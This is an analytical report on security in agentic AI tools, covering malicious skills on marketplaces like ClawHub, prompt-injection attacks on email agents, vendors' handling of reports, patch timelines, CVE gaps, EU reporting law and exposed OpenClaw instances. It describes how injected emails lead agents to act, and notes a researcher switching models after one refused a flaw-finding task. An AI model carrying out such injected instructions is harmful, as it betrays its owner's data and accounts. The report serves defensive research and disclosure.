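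This is good evidence that scanners flag too much, but it doesn't show that 99.5% of flagged skills are safe. A language model did the comparison, using at most a few hundred lines from each project. Two researchers checked 18 projects by hand and judged all of them benign, but with a sample that small, the true rate of bad projects could still be as high as about 15%. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The 0.52% figure doesn't apply to ClawHub, because the researchers excluded its skills from this test for lack of a GitHub project to compare them with.

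Holzbauer and colleagues also found a risk that examining a skill's text would not reveal. Skills.sh and another marketplace, SkillsDirectory, link to skills on GitHub instead of storing copies. If a project's owner has given up an account name, a stranger may be able to register it and replace the skill. The researchers found 121 skills exposed this way. ClawHub avoids most of this risk by storing the skills itself.

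### The reviewers' workload

People could check the flagged skills, but ClawHub would need many reviewers. The May data include 25,710 suspicious or malicious verdicts from ClawHub. Assuming each takes 15 minutes to review, checking them all would take about 6,400 hours, or nearly four years for one person working 1,700 hours a year.

Fifteen minutes per skill may be an overestimate. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,428 flagged cases on ClawHub in about two person-months, or roughly five minutes each. At that speed, ClawHub's backlog would take about 15 months to clear. But these were experienced analysts looking for specific accidental flaws, such as places where a skill might print a password. Deciding whether a whole skill is malicious should usually take longer.

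Most of the work of reviewing flagged skills would go into dismissing false alarms. Li, Guo and colleagues confirmed 315 of the 848 skills flagged for dangerous code and 22 of the 433 flagged for leaking passwords or keys. They also tried using language models to confirm cases, but judged none accurate enough to replace manual review. One model kept 90.5% of the real code flaws, but 40% of the cases it accepted were false alarms.

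New uploads are a bigger problem than the backlog. OpenClaw reports scanning thousands of new skills and updates a day. If that means 2,000, and 38% are still judged suspicious or malicious, reviewers would have about 760 cases a day. At 15 minutes each, ClawHub would need 24 people working eight-hour days, though many cases would surely be small updates that take less time.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI did require an earlier kind of add-on, the plugin, to pass both automated and human checks before it could enter the ChatGPT plugin store. Plugins ran on their providers' servers and could make only the types of request they had declared, so reviewers had a well-defined set of actions to examine. But writing a plugin required programming, few people adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Anyone who can write instructions can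 write a skill, which makes skills more popular and much harder to review.

Automated checks are far cheaper than human review. At the prices Yang and colleagues report, running skill-vetter with its best model on all 67,453 skills would cost about $80. Human review is better reserved for cases such as popular skills, new publishers and skills that request access they don't seem to need.

### Whether layered checks still help

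Automatic screening works best on known malware in bundled code, because once antivirus companies recognise a harmful file, a marketplace can easily block every copy. It is bad at detecting harmful intent in plain language, because the same sentence can be legitimate in one skill and an attack in another. Language models have improved this detection, but their verdicts are still too inconsistent to rely on alone.

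Imperfect checks can still be useful in combination, because an attacker who must evade antivirus engines, code rules, a language model and a publisher check has more work to do than one who only needs a week-old account. During ClawHavoc, one account uploaded 677 packages. That would be considerably harder now because ClawHub automatically bans publishers of known malware. The share of skills judged malicious was 12% in Koi's first audit and 0.3% in the May data. The methods differed too much for a proper comparison, but the checks probably account for some of the difference.

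The extra effort for attackers may be modest, however. They can use AI to write new instructions as easily as honest publishers can, and because OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is open source, they can test a skill privately before uploading it. Li, Wu and colleagues mention a campaign in July 2026 that gathered more than 1.7 million installations before anyone stopped it.

Checks on the publisher may be harder to evade. In the May data, 50 of the 206 malicious verdicts were for skills that no scanner had flagged. For those, ClawScan relied on evidence such as the skill's origin and moderation history. An attacker can't change a publishing record as quickly as a skill's instructions.

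## Whether reported flaws get fixed

Makers of well-known agentic tools have fixed several serious flaws within days of a report, but many other makers never answer reports. Nobody has measured what share of reported flaws in agentic tools gets fixed. The best figures cover software in general, where vendors take about as long to fix a flaw as they did ten years ago, and maintainers leave most flaws unfixed when reports arrive in bulk.

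### Where to send a report

A researcher who discovers that a stranger's email can make an AI assistant forward private messages first has to find someone at the company to tell. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and the wider web for reporting channels at 264 AI companies, drawn from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found a channel at 168 companies (64%). About 40% of the 264 offered rewards, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% published only an email address or similar contact.

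Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science platforms. Gartner favours significant products in its lists, so small companies that build agents around someone else's model may well be less likely than average to have a channel.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The others may still accept reports about them. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI flaws, for example, but the company had patched one that let a prompt injection run code through its coding agent. The main problem with such policies is that researchers can't tell whether the company will accept a report. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest. A safe harbour offers researchers some legal protection if they follow the rules. Policies that mentioned AI were also about twice as likely to specify how soon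 the company would respond. These figures date from August 2025, and companies had been revising their policies quickly, so more policies probably mention AI flaws now.

A researcher who finds an address for reporting a flaw may still reach the wrong company. If an assistant runs on another company's model, the assistant's maker can't retrain the model, and the model's developer can't change the harness. Piao and colleagues want application makers either to pass such reports on to their model supplier or to name the supplier so that researchers can report to it directly.

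### One report for several companies

Longpre and colleagues designed their reporting system, FLARE-AI, partly for flaws that concern several organisations. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The first two answers determine which questions come next.

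Reporters wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted detail. FLARE-AI therefore has six required fields, but reporters can fill in up to 30. Developers told the team that they need to know a model's version and how the user accessed it, since the same Claude model may run on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Most existing forms identify the model only by name.

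FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. If the reporter has named a model, the system lists the developers, coordinating bodies and databases that should receive the file. The reporter can send the file to them or download it. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which is sensible because a collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

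Security researchers tested early versions of the system by reporting real flaws they had found before. The team then changed confusing terms and added missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Whether anyone answers

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, would have benefited from such a system. They developed a prompt injection attack that eventually worked against all 63 email agents they tested. They reported it to 67 vendors, 63 that make those agents and four that make frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 agent makers (29%) did. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers. The flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out.

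Some vendors may have needed more time, since the researchers describe the remaining reported flaws as under review or being fixed. Because these flaws were still open, Wu and colleagues withheld the CVE numbers and the vendors' names. This keeps attackers from using the paper as a list of targets, but customers can't find out whether their own assistant is vulnerable, and the vendors face little public pressure to fix the flaws.

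Public pressure seems to speed up fixes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that vendors released patches sooner once a flaw was public. Disclosure deadlines rely on this effect. But if the vendor has no fix, publishing the flaw exposes users who can do little except stop using the tool.

When Johann Rehberger reported flaws to the makers of much better-known products, the responses ranged from a quick fix to silence. He writes on his blog, Embrace The Red, that some of the flaws were still open when his series of posts began in August 2025. He doesn't say how many vendors responded in each way, so his account doesn't give a response rate. But it does show that even large companies with popular products don't always reply.

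By contrast, CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent and Ethiack's on OpenClaw each led to a fix within about two days. But these were serious flaws in well-known products, and companies like to publicise quick fixes. The maker of a little-known tool may have no security staff and no reputation to protect.

### Why makers turn down prompt injection reports

Some makers reply only to say that they don't consider the problem a security flaw. Of the policies Piao and colleagues studied, 14 mentioned prompt injection, and 10 of those accepted reports about it. Only 3 of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to break its own safety rules. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. That reason doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, where a stranger attacks the user.

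Companies gave other reasons for rejecting various kinds of AI flaws. Eight wanted proof of real harm, and seven considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Five excluded problems that testers couldn't reproduce consistently. Four thought the risk was low, including GitHub, which accepted it to make its product more usable. Two said they couldn't patch the problem. OpenAI, for instance, argued that bug bounties are poorly suited to model weaknesses because these are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

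These arguments have some merit. A company that paid for every new wording of an attack could keep paying indefinitely without making its product much safer. A report that an agent obeyed a hidden instruction is also of limited use if it doesn't show what an attacker would gain.

Companies can deal with both problems by judging a report by its effect. Piao and colleagues argue that if an attack leaks private data, the vendor should pay to fix it whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. Many companies already do this. When policies described AI flaws by their result, such as one customer gaining access to another's data, they put the flaws in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. One company accepted certain AI reports only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. That rule would cover an assistant tricked into deleting its owner's mail but not a chatbot tricked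 into swearing.

Researchers shouldn't have to show that an attack on a language model works every time, since even a low success rate leaves a real risk. They can report how many of, say, 50 attempts succeeded, and the model's maker can repeat the test after changing something. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent didn't work every time, but OpenAI still fixed the flaws behind it.

Prompt injection can't be patched in the model, but it can be at least partly patched in the harness. Wu and colleagues reported an attack that used emails making false claims about the state of the mailbox. Their defence checks such claims against the mail server, and checks that the proposed action fits the user's request, before the agent can act. The attack succeeded in 73.5% of 480 trials without the defence and in none with it. They designed the defence for their own attack, so other attacks may well get past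 it. But a vendor could ship it in an update as ordinary code, so calling the flaw "unpatchable" is a weak reason to refuse the report.

### How long fixes take

A November 2026 study by Lbath and colleagues provides the broadest data on what happens after a vendor accepts a report. One part rates how well AI systems can find, prove and fix flaws. AI agents searched more than 50,000 sources for evidence and scored it, and two of the authors reviewed every step in the resulting map of capabilities. Another part compares common predictions about AI and security with public records, including 304,028 CVE records published since 2018.

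The researchers sampled 1,417 of the 14,738 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. They spread the sample across every quarter since 2016 and measured the time from the first report to the release of the advisory. For flaws that vendors had fixed, the median time was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

All of those medians fall just within the 120-day deadline, so many vendors apparently use nearly all the time they are allowed. If so, a shorter deadline might produce faster fixes, but probably also more rushed ones and more flaws published without a fix. The median rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, too few to show that vendors have started to fall behind.

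The median time to fix leaves out flaws that vendors never fixed. Suppose a programme reports ten flaws, and the vendor fixes five in about 100 days each and ignores the rest. The median is still about 100 days. So we can't tell from a stable median whether vendors fix as large a share of reports as they used to.

The data also cover software in general and include no separate figure for agentic tools. OpenClaw releases several versions a week and can ship a fix far sooner than a company that updates its product every quarter. But the author of a small MCP server may have moved on to another project and never read the report.

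The record of Google's Chrome browser is more encouraging. Lbath and colleagues found that its developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Fixes took only 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. Those reports may have been clearer or come with better proof, or the flaws may have been more urgent or easier to fix.

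### Which reports lead to fixes

Lbath and colleagues also compared the share of reports that ended in a fix across three categories: curated reports, which the finder carefully selects and prepares; reports sent in bulk to outside maintainers; and reports that arrive through a system the software's owner already uses.

| Programme | Type of report | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing of open-source projects | Built into the owner's work | 23,907 | 71% |
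| Project Zero, a Google research team | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, a Google AI agent | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, a bug-finding project | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, automated testing of the Linux kernel | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet, OpenAI's open-source initiative | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
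| XBOW, an AI agent on a bug bounty platform | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Owners fixed 58 to 94% of the curated reports and 5 to 26% of the bulk ones. The programmes also examined different software and found flaws of different severity, so the gap is not good evidence that careful reporting gets more flaws fixed. A team that picks its targets by hand may choose important projects with active maintainers, who would fix more flaws however they were reported.

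Some of the reports were also wrong. The companies that received XBOW's reports had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those to be genuine, so many of the other 28% never needed a fix.

The figures also allow different amounts of time for fixes. Those for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot count fixes within 90 days, while most of the others count everything fixed by a certain date. OpenAI announced Patch the Planet in June 2026, and the count comes from November, so some of the unfixed reports may have been only a few weeks old. Project Zero's figure covers reports from 2019 to 2021 as they stood in February 2022, so most vendors had much longer to fix the flaws.

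Anthropic's two rows make a somewhat fairer comparison because both sets of flaws came from the same company. Owners fixed 25% of the flaws that a security firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic reported directly. Review probably helped, although the firm may have received the more serious flaws or started earlier.

Syzbot and OSS-Fuzz, the two oldest automated programmes, predate the use of language models to find flaws, so careless AI-written reports can't explain syzbot's low fix rate. OSS-Fuzz sent more reports than all the bulk programmes in the table combined, yet owners fixed 71% of the reported flaws within 90 days. Owners seem able to handle many reports when they arrive as part of normal work, although this comparison is again between different projects.

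Companies that search their own code have a similar advantage. Lbath and colleagues note that after three vendors scanned their own products, they shipped many times more fixes than before. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic can do the same with its agents, since the people who find flaws work alongside those who can fix them. OpenClaw's maintainers depend much more on what outsiders send them.

The study therefore advises finders who use AI to send maintainers only confirmed flaws, each with a proposed fix. It also suggests that funders pay for reviews and patches before more findings. The evidence for ready-made patches is promising but limited, with maintainers merging 69% of the patches that one programme submitted. This advice is also relevant to FLARE-AI, because sending one report to a dozen organisations saves the reporter a lot of work but gives a dozen teams another report to read.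 If reporting becomes easier and the number of people who can repair the code stays the same, the share of reports that leads to a fix could fall.

### Flaws without a CVE number

Even when a flaw has a fix, the people who need to install it may not find out about the flaw. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026), an article from IBM's security division, reports that by the time OpenClaw had published more than 255 advisories, new ones were appearing faster than the CVE system could number them. As a result, many advisories had no CVE number, though the article gives no count.

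Companies often rely on CVE numbers to decide what to update. A typical scanner lists the software on each machine and looks for matching CVE records. Suppose an employee has installed an old copy of OpenClaw with a serious flaw. The maintainers have published an advisory and a fix, but the flaw has no CVE number. The scanner reports nothing, so the security team may assume the machine is safe. The flaw will also be missing from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which lists flaws by CVE number.

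People who install every new version of OpenClaw get the fixes whether or not the flaws have CVE numbers. Missing numbers mainly hurt organisations that test updates first and use CVE records to decide which are urgent. These organisations can also follow the advisories on the project's GitHub page, but doing this by hand for every agentic tool in a large company would be tedious.

Any study that counts CVE records, including the one by Lbath and colleagues, will miss flaws that never received a CVE number. If fast-growing agentic tools have more of these unnumbered flaws than other software does, such studies will make the tools look safer than they are.

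Ristig and Hill think the backlog is only part of the problem, because the numbering system was built for distinct software flaws and many failures of AI agents first appear as research posts or odd behaviour. They seem right about prompt injection, where it can be hard to tell whether two attacks exploit the same flaw. But most of OpenClaw's advisories describe ordinary bugs that fit the system well and mainly need numbers assigned faster. Some flaws also remain unfixed after receiving numbers, including 16 in email agents.

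### What EU law requires

Most of this process depends on the manufacturer's goodwill, but since 11 September 2026 the European Union has made one part of it a legal duty. *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), part of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products once they become aware of it. They must notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time through a single online platform.

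Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, except that the final report is due within a month.

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include devices, apps and computer programs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). An assistant sold as an app should therefore fall under it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a service that people can reach only through a website.

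Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the reporting duty covers products already on the EU market, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that it continues after the maker stops supporting a product. Makers don't have to search their old products for flaws, but a customer complaint or a news story can be enough to start the countdown to the reporting deadline.

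Open-source projects have a narrower duty to report. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), open-source stewards, the organisations that support such projects, must report only to the extent that they help develop the product. The OpenClaw Foundation might count as a steward, but an MCP server that one person wrote and abandoned may have no one to report for it.

The word "exploited" limits the duty far more than any of this. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, points out that the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so makers generally don't have to report a newly discovered one. The attack on 63 email agents would not trigger the duty by itself, because the researchers used only their own accounts and made-up data. Most of the flaws Rehberger reported would not trigger it either, unless criminals had also used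 them.

Evidence of exploitation may be especially hard to get for agentic tools. A hijacked assistant uses the access its owner gave it, so a stolen file can look in the logs like a file the owner asked it to send. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops AI systems for cyber defence, argues more broadly that automated attacks will either be so common that reporting them means little or leave too few traces for makers to notice them. He leaves open whether the Act's obligations cover prompt injection at all.

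The reporting duty also sets no deadline for the fix. The 14 days for the final report start only when a fix or other protective measure is available, so a maker without one can meet both early deadlines and still leave its users exposed. The authorities would at least know about the problem and could press the maker to act.

The duty to fix vulnerabilities starts later, on 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's other rules begin to apply. Manufacturers will then have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", distribute security updates and run a process for coordinated disclosure. Companies with no reporting channel will have to create one to sell covered products in the EU. Unlike the reporting duty, the duty to fix vulnerabilities lasts only for the product's support period, and the phrase "without delay" leaves the number of days allowed open to dispute.

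## Whether fixes reach users before attackers do

When OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, every user got the fix at once because the agent runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenClaw's maintainers were about as quick to fix the flaw Ethiack had found, but only people who installed the new version got the fix. More than a week later, internet scans still found over 12,000 copies that an attacker could take over. Attackers often start exploiting newly published flaws in ordinary software within days, much sooner than most owners update.

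### Hosted and self-hosted tools

The maker of a hosted tool can fix a flaw before disclosing it. After the fix, no vulnerable copy of the hosted software remains, so the disclosure is of little use against that product, though it may give someone an idea for attacking a competitor's. Until the fix, however, the flaw exposes every user at once. Many hosted products also include a part that runs on the user's machine, such as a browser extension, which needs updating like any other installed software.

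The owner of a self-hosted tool has to hear about the new version, decide to install it and restart the tool. This is hard for companies with OpenClaw, which in March 2026 had no central way to install patches and no console that showed a company which of its staff were running it, according to VentureBeat. Software distributors can add further delays. After the makers of one web library released a security fix in August 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* page still listed the library as vulnerable in every current version of Debian, a widely used edition of Linux. People who got the library through Debian could not get the fix there.

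One update is also not enough. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes: A Source-Code Audit of the Agent Runtime Layer* (2026) draws on 602 OpenClaw advisories published between 31 January and 15 May. Someone who installed the January fix and never updated again would have missed the fixes for most of them.

### OpenClaw after the January fix

The 29 January release that fixed Ethiack's flaw also fixed two other serious ones. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a scan by the security company SecurityScorecard had found 28,663 internet addresses with exposed OpenClaw control panels, the web pages from which owners run the assistant. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote takeover.

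Both numbers then rose. Heal Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports 42,900 addresses and 15,200 instances open to takeover. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's Jeremy Turner explains that later scans for a flaw usually find less exposure than the first. With OpenClaw, later scans found more because new users kept arriving.

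The proportions look a little better than the counts, as the vulnerable share fell from about 45% to 35%. If both scans used the same method, only 2,388 of the 14,237 additional addresses (17%) were vulnerable. Most new owners probably installed a fixed version, while many existing owners left their old copies running. These percentages are rough because the reports count addresses in one place and instances in another. SiliconANGLE also reports 63%, which doesn't follow from either pair of counts.

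The tool's name also gives a rough indication of which copies had been updated. It became OpenClaw around the time the fix came out, so a control panel still titled Clawdbot or Moltbot was probably running vulnerable code. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), an article by the security company Hunt.io, sorted 17,470 instances by title on 3 February. Clawdbot accounted for 68.9%, Moltbot for 22.3% and OpenClaw for 8.8%. By this measure, fewer than one in ten exposed copies had the fix after five days. The article describes the flaw incorrectly, but that shouldn't affect a count of page titles. A bigger concern is that some of the records may have been several days old, which would make owners look slower to update than they were.

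In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz describes daily scans of the whole internet that Bitsight ran from 27 January to 8 February. The number of Clawdbot panels fell, but the number of Moltbot panels kept growing after the tool was renamed again. Cruz couldn't explain why people were still installing a version that was current for only two or three days. Before the change to OpenClaw, owners could set the tool up without a login.

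None of these scans directly measures patch adoption, such as how many of the machines that were vulnerable on one day had the fix a week later. Researchers have measured this for other software, with discouraging results. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) reviews several such studies. After flaws in the encryption software OpenSSL were disclosed in 2002, Rescorla found that more than two thirds of the affected servers were still vulnerable two weeks later. The security firm SRLabs estimated that about 40% of computers running Parity, a program for a blockchain network, were still vulnerable a month after an advisory.

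*How quickly do we patch?* (Kopriva, 2025) examined 30 months of scan data for flaws that attackers were known to be using. For most of these flaws, the number of vulnerable systems fell slowly and then began to level off. The few sharp drops came from organisations retiring an old product rather than rushing to patch it. The scanning service could detect only 200 to 250 of the roughly 1,380 flaws in CISA's catalogue and was sometimes wrong about whether a system was vulnerable, so these results are broad trends rather than exact rates.

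### Why the counts range from 21,000 to 500,000

Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives totals of 28,663 addresses, 40,214 instances and 23,505 active control panels from SecurityScorecard's first report. One address can host several instances, and an instance can get a new address when its owner moves it to another rented server.

Vulnerable copies of OpenClaw are a third category, and scanners could not detect many of them. The flaw Ethiack found worked through the owner's web browser, so, as the University of Toronto warned, it also endangered copies that accepted connections only from the machine they ran on. Those copies needed the fix even though they could not be reached from the public internet.

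The scanners also searched in different ways. For *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the search company Censys looked for pages with either of the two older names, which left out copies that already said OpenClaw. Cruz's total covers every distinct instance that appeared on any of 13 days, including those online only briefly. On 12 February, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported a much larger total from SecurityScorecard's continuing scans.

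The highest figure, almost half a million instances, comes from Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who searched Censys' database during an interview with VentureBeat. The count had been 230,000 a week earlier. A week after Maor's search, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reported only 63,070 from the same database. OpenClaw can hardly have lost seven eighths of its exposed instances in a week, so the two searches must have counted different things. CyberDesserts published its query, which covered four network ports and included only very recent scans. VentureBeat doesn't give Maor's query.

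| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Pages with one of the two older names | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | All instances seen on the default port over 13 days | over 30,000 |
| 9 February | SiliconANGLE | Addresses with an exposed control panel | 28,663 |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | Instances reachable from the internet | over 135,000 |
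| 24 March | VentureBeat | Results of a live search, query unpublished | almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Recently confirmed instances on four ports | 63,070 |

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by 53% between the February peak and its own count at the end of March, partly because owners heeded the warnings. This is doubtful because nearly all the instances it counted were on OpenClaw's default port, where Hunt.io had found only 47.3% of instances in early February. If that proportion still held, the full total would have been about 133,000, almost the same as the peak. This comparison with the peak assumes that SecurityScorecard had also searched other ports.

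Even a real fall in exposure wouldn't show that owners had installed the fixes. As CyberDesserts points out, an owner who closes the port disappears from the count without changing the software. Closing the port keeps strangers from connecting directly, but it would not have stopped Ethiack's attack.

### Exposed is not the same as hacked

An exposed instance is one that strangers can reach, whether or not anyone has broken in. Çelebi (2026) wrote that hackers were "compromising more than 28,000 systems worldwide", apparently misreading SecurityScorecard's count of exposed addresses.

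Censys found that most exposed instances still required a token, a secret code that works like a password, before a visitor could do anything. HKU's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* reported a little over 900 with no login in the tool's early days. However, a login didn't guarantee safety, because Cruz found that OpenClaw would accept the single letter "a" as a token.

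Attackers were looking for OpenClaw installations. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's default port and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers ignored the language model and tried to get past the login or make the software revert to its pre-patch behaviour. CyberDesserts reports that the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing that port on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use the port, so not all of these probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

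There is much less evidence of successful break-ins. On 4 February the University of Toronto knew of no confirmed widespread attacks. VentureBeat describes one apparent victim, a British chief executive whose computer a criminal offered for sale on 22 February for $25,000. The main selling point was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, which had stored private conversations and access keys in unencrypted files. VentureBeat doesn't say how the criminal got in, so the break-in may not have involved an unpatched flaw.

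An intruder who controls an instance could turn off its requests for approval and run commands on the owner's machine, according to MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attack methods. But nobody knows how many of the 12,812 vulnerable instances attackers took over.

### Whether publishing a fix helps attackers

Owners need to know that a fix exists, but the fix also shows attackers roughly where the flaw is. OpenClaw's public records make its flaws particularly easy to locate. To get the code from just before each repair, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* looked up the 602 advisories in a public database and found the exact change that fixed the flaw in all but 130 cases, and an attacker could do the same.

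Attackers could learn of security fixes before users received them even before language models existed. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) examined the Firefox browser, whose developers added security fixes to its public code before releasing them to users in an update. The researchers ranked recent changes by how likely each was to be a security fix, then calculated how many an attacker would have to read before finding one. An attacker who found a fix before the update would have extra time to exploit the flaw.

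The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents have made the problem far worse. Madhavapeddy cites a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers, that let outsiders read files they shouldn't be able to see. According to OSV's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), somebody reported the flaw on 11 August, a proposed fix became public on 14 August, and the fixed version came out on 20 August. Willison (2026) reports that a website began receiving probes for this type of flaw about ten minutes after the proposed fix became public, and thinks automated programs are watching public code for such changes.

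Web servers receive probes for common flaws all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence. Madhavapeddy's AI agents found the flaw when given only a rough idea of it. (Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.) *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as writing that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough. If so, an embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before publication, may fail as soon as anyone mentions which part of the program is affected.

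Other demonstrations support this. The Decoder reports that a researcher named Anand used a language model to turn a patch for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports that PraisonAI, an agentic tool, was scanned less than four hours after a flaw in it was published. But the first two were experiments by researchers and the third was a scan, so none shows that criminals are breaking in sooner than before.

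### What the records of attacks show

Lbath and colleagues found no sign in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws that the time from publication to attack is shrinking, as it should be if criminals were routinely turning fixes into attacks within minutes. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30% were listed on or before the day of the record, also with no trend. Public attack code appeared later in 2026, at a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

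These figures are reassuring, but they include only records published up to mid-July 2026, and Madhavapeddy's case came in August. Lbath and colleagues also can't tell whether attackers have yet to use AI on a large scale or are using it in ways the catalogue misses. For example, CISA might never learn of an attack on a little-known MCP server.

The data also measures from the date of the CVE record, which can come after the fix is public. The flaw in cohttp got its CVE record on 29 August, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026), 15 days after the fix became public. If attackers had used the flaw within an hour of seeing the fix, and CISA had listed it the next day, the listing would have come two weeks before the record, as if the attackers had known about the flaw in advance. Some of the 24 to 30% may be cases like this, in which the fix did help the attackers.

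Lbath and colleagues cite contrary evidence from the security company Mandiant. In 2018 and 2019, the first attack Mandiant observed on a vulnerability came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the average had fallen to 5 days, and for 2025 Mandiant estimates −7 days, meaning that attacks began an average of a week before the patch was available.

Both measures can be right. Mandiant measures from the patch to the first attack it knows of, while Lbath and colleagues measure from the CVE record to the date CISA lists the flaw. Mandiant also uses a mean, which a few extreme cases can shift sharply. If attackers use five flaws 3 days after the patch and a sixth 57 days before it, the mean is −7 days but the median is still 3. Most of the decline in Mandiant's figure happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, while the series from Lbath and colleagues begins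 in 2022.

Mandiant's negative figure is weak support for Madhavapeddy's argument. When an attack begins before the patch exists, the attackers can't have learned of the flaw from the patch. More secrecy about fixes would not prevent such attacks, though a faster fix would shorten them.

Owners of self-hosted tools have reason to worry even if attackers aren't getting faster. In the best study Lbath and colleagues found, silent updates, which install without asking, took 27 days to reach half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, and manual updates took 41 days. If attackers start within a week, most owners will update too late with either method. The small size of CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws suggests that most flaws never attract attackers, but owners can't easily predict which ones will.

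### Ways to protect users sooner

Automatic updates have the best evidence of getting fixes to users quickly. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* cites work by Frei and colleagues, who found that automatic updates affect how fast users get a patch more than any other factor. Developers can go further and make old versions stop working. The cryptocurrency Zcash does this when it upgrades its network, so nobody can keep using an outdated release indefinitely. An AI assistant could similarly be designed not to start if it had missed several months of security fixes, though its owner might then be unable to use it when they need it.

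But an update channel can also deliver malicious code. The University of Toronto urged people to install OpenClaw's fix, and in the same notice advised them to turn off automatic downloads from NPM, a service that distributes software packages. Attackers had taken over NPM accounts in late 2025 and added harmful code to several packages. Waiting a day or two before each update would give others time to notice a bad release, but it would also give attackers some of the time they need. Owners may also turn off updates because new versions change how the tool works. OpenClaw now has a separate release that gets only security fixes, which helps with this problem.

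Makers can also keep the fix private until users can install it. OpenClaw did so after an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The maintainers handled the flaws in private advisories and shipped the repairs in both their newest and long-term versions. If cohttp's developers had done the same, attackers would not have had six days when the fix was public but not yet released. Once an open-source release is out, though, anyone can compare it with the previous version. PentesterLab (2026) therefore suggests fixes that reveal less, for example by tidying up the surrounding code in an earlier release or removing a whole risky function instead of correcting one line. However, larger changes are harder to review and can introduce new bugs.

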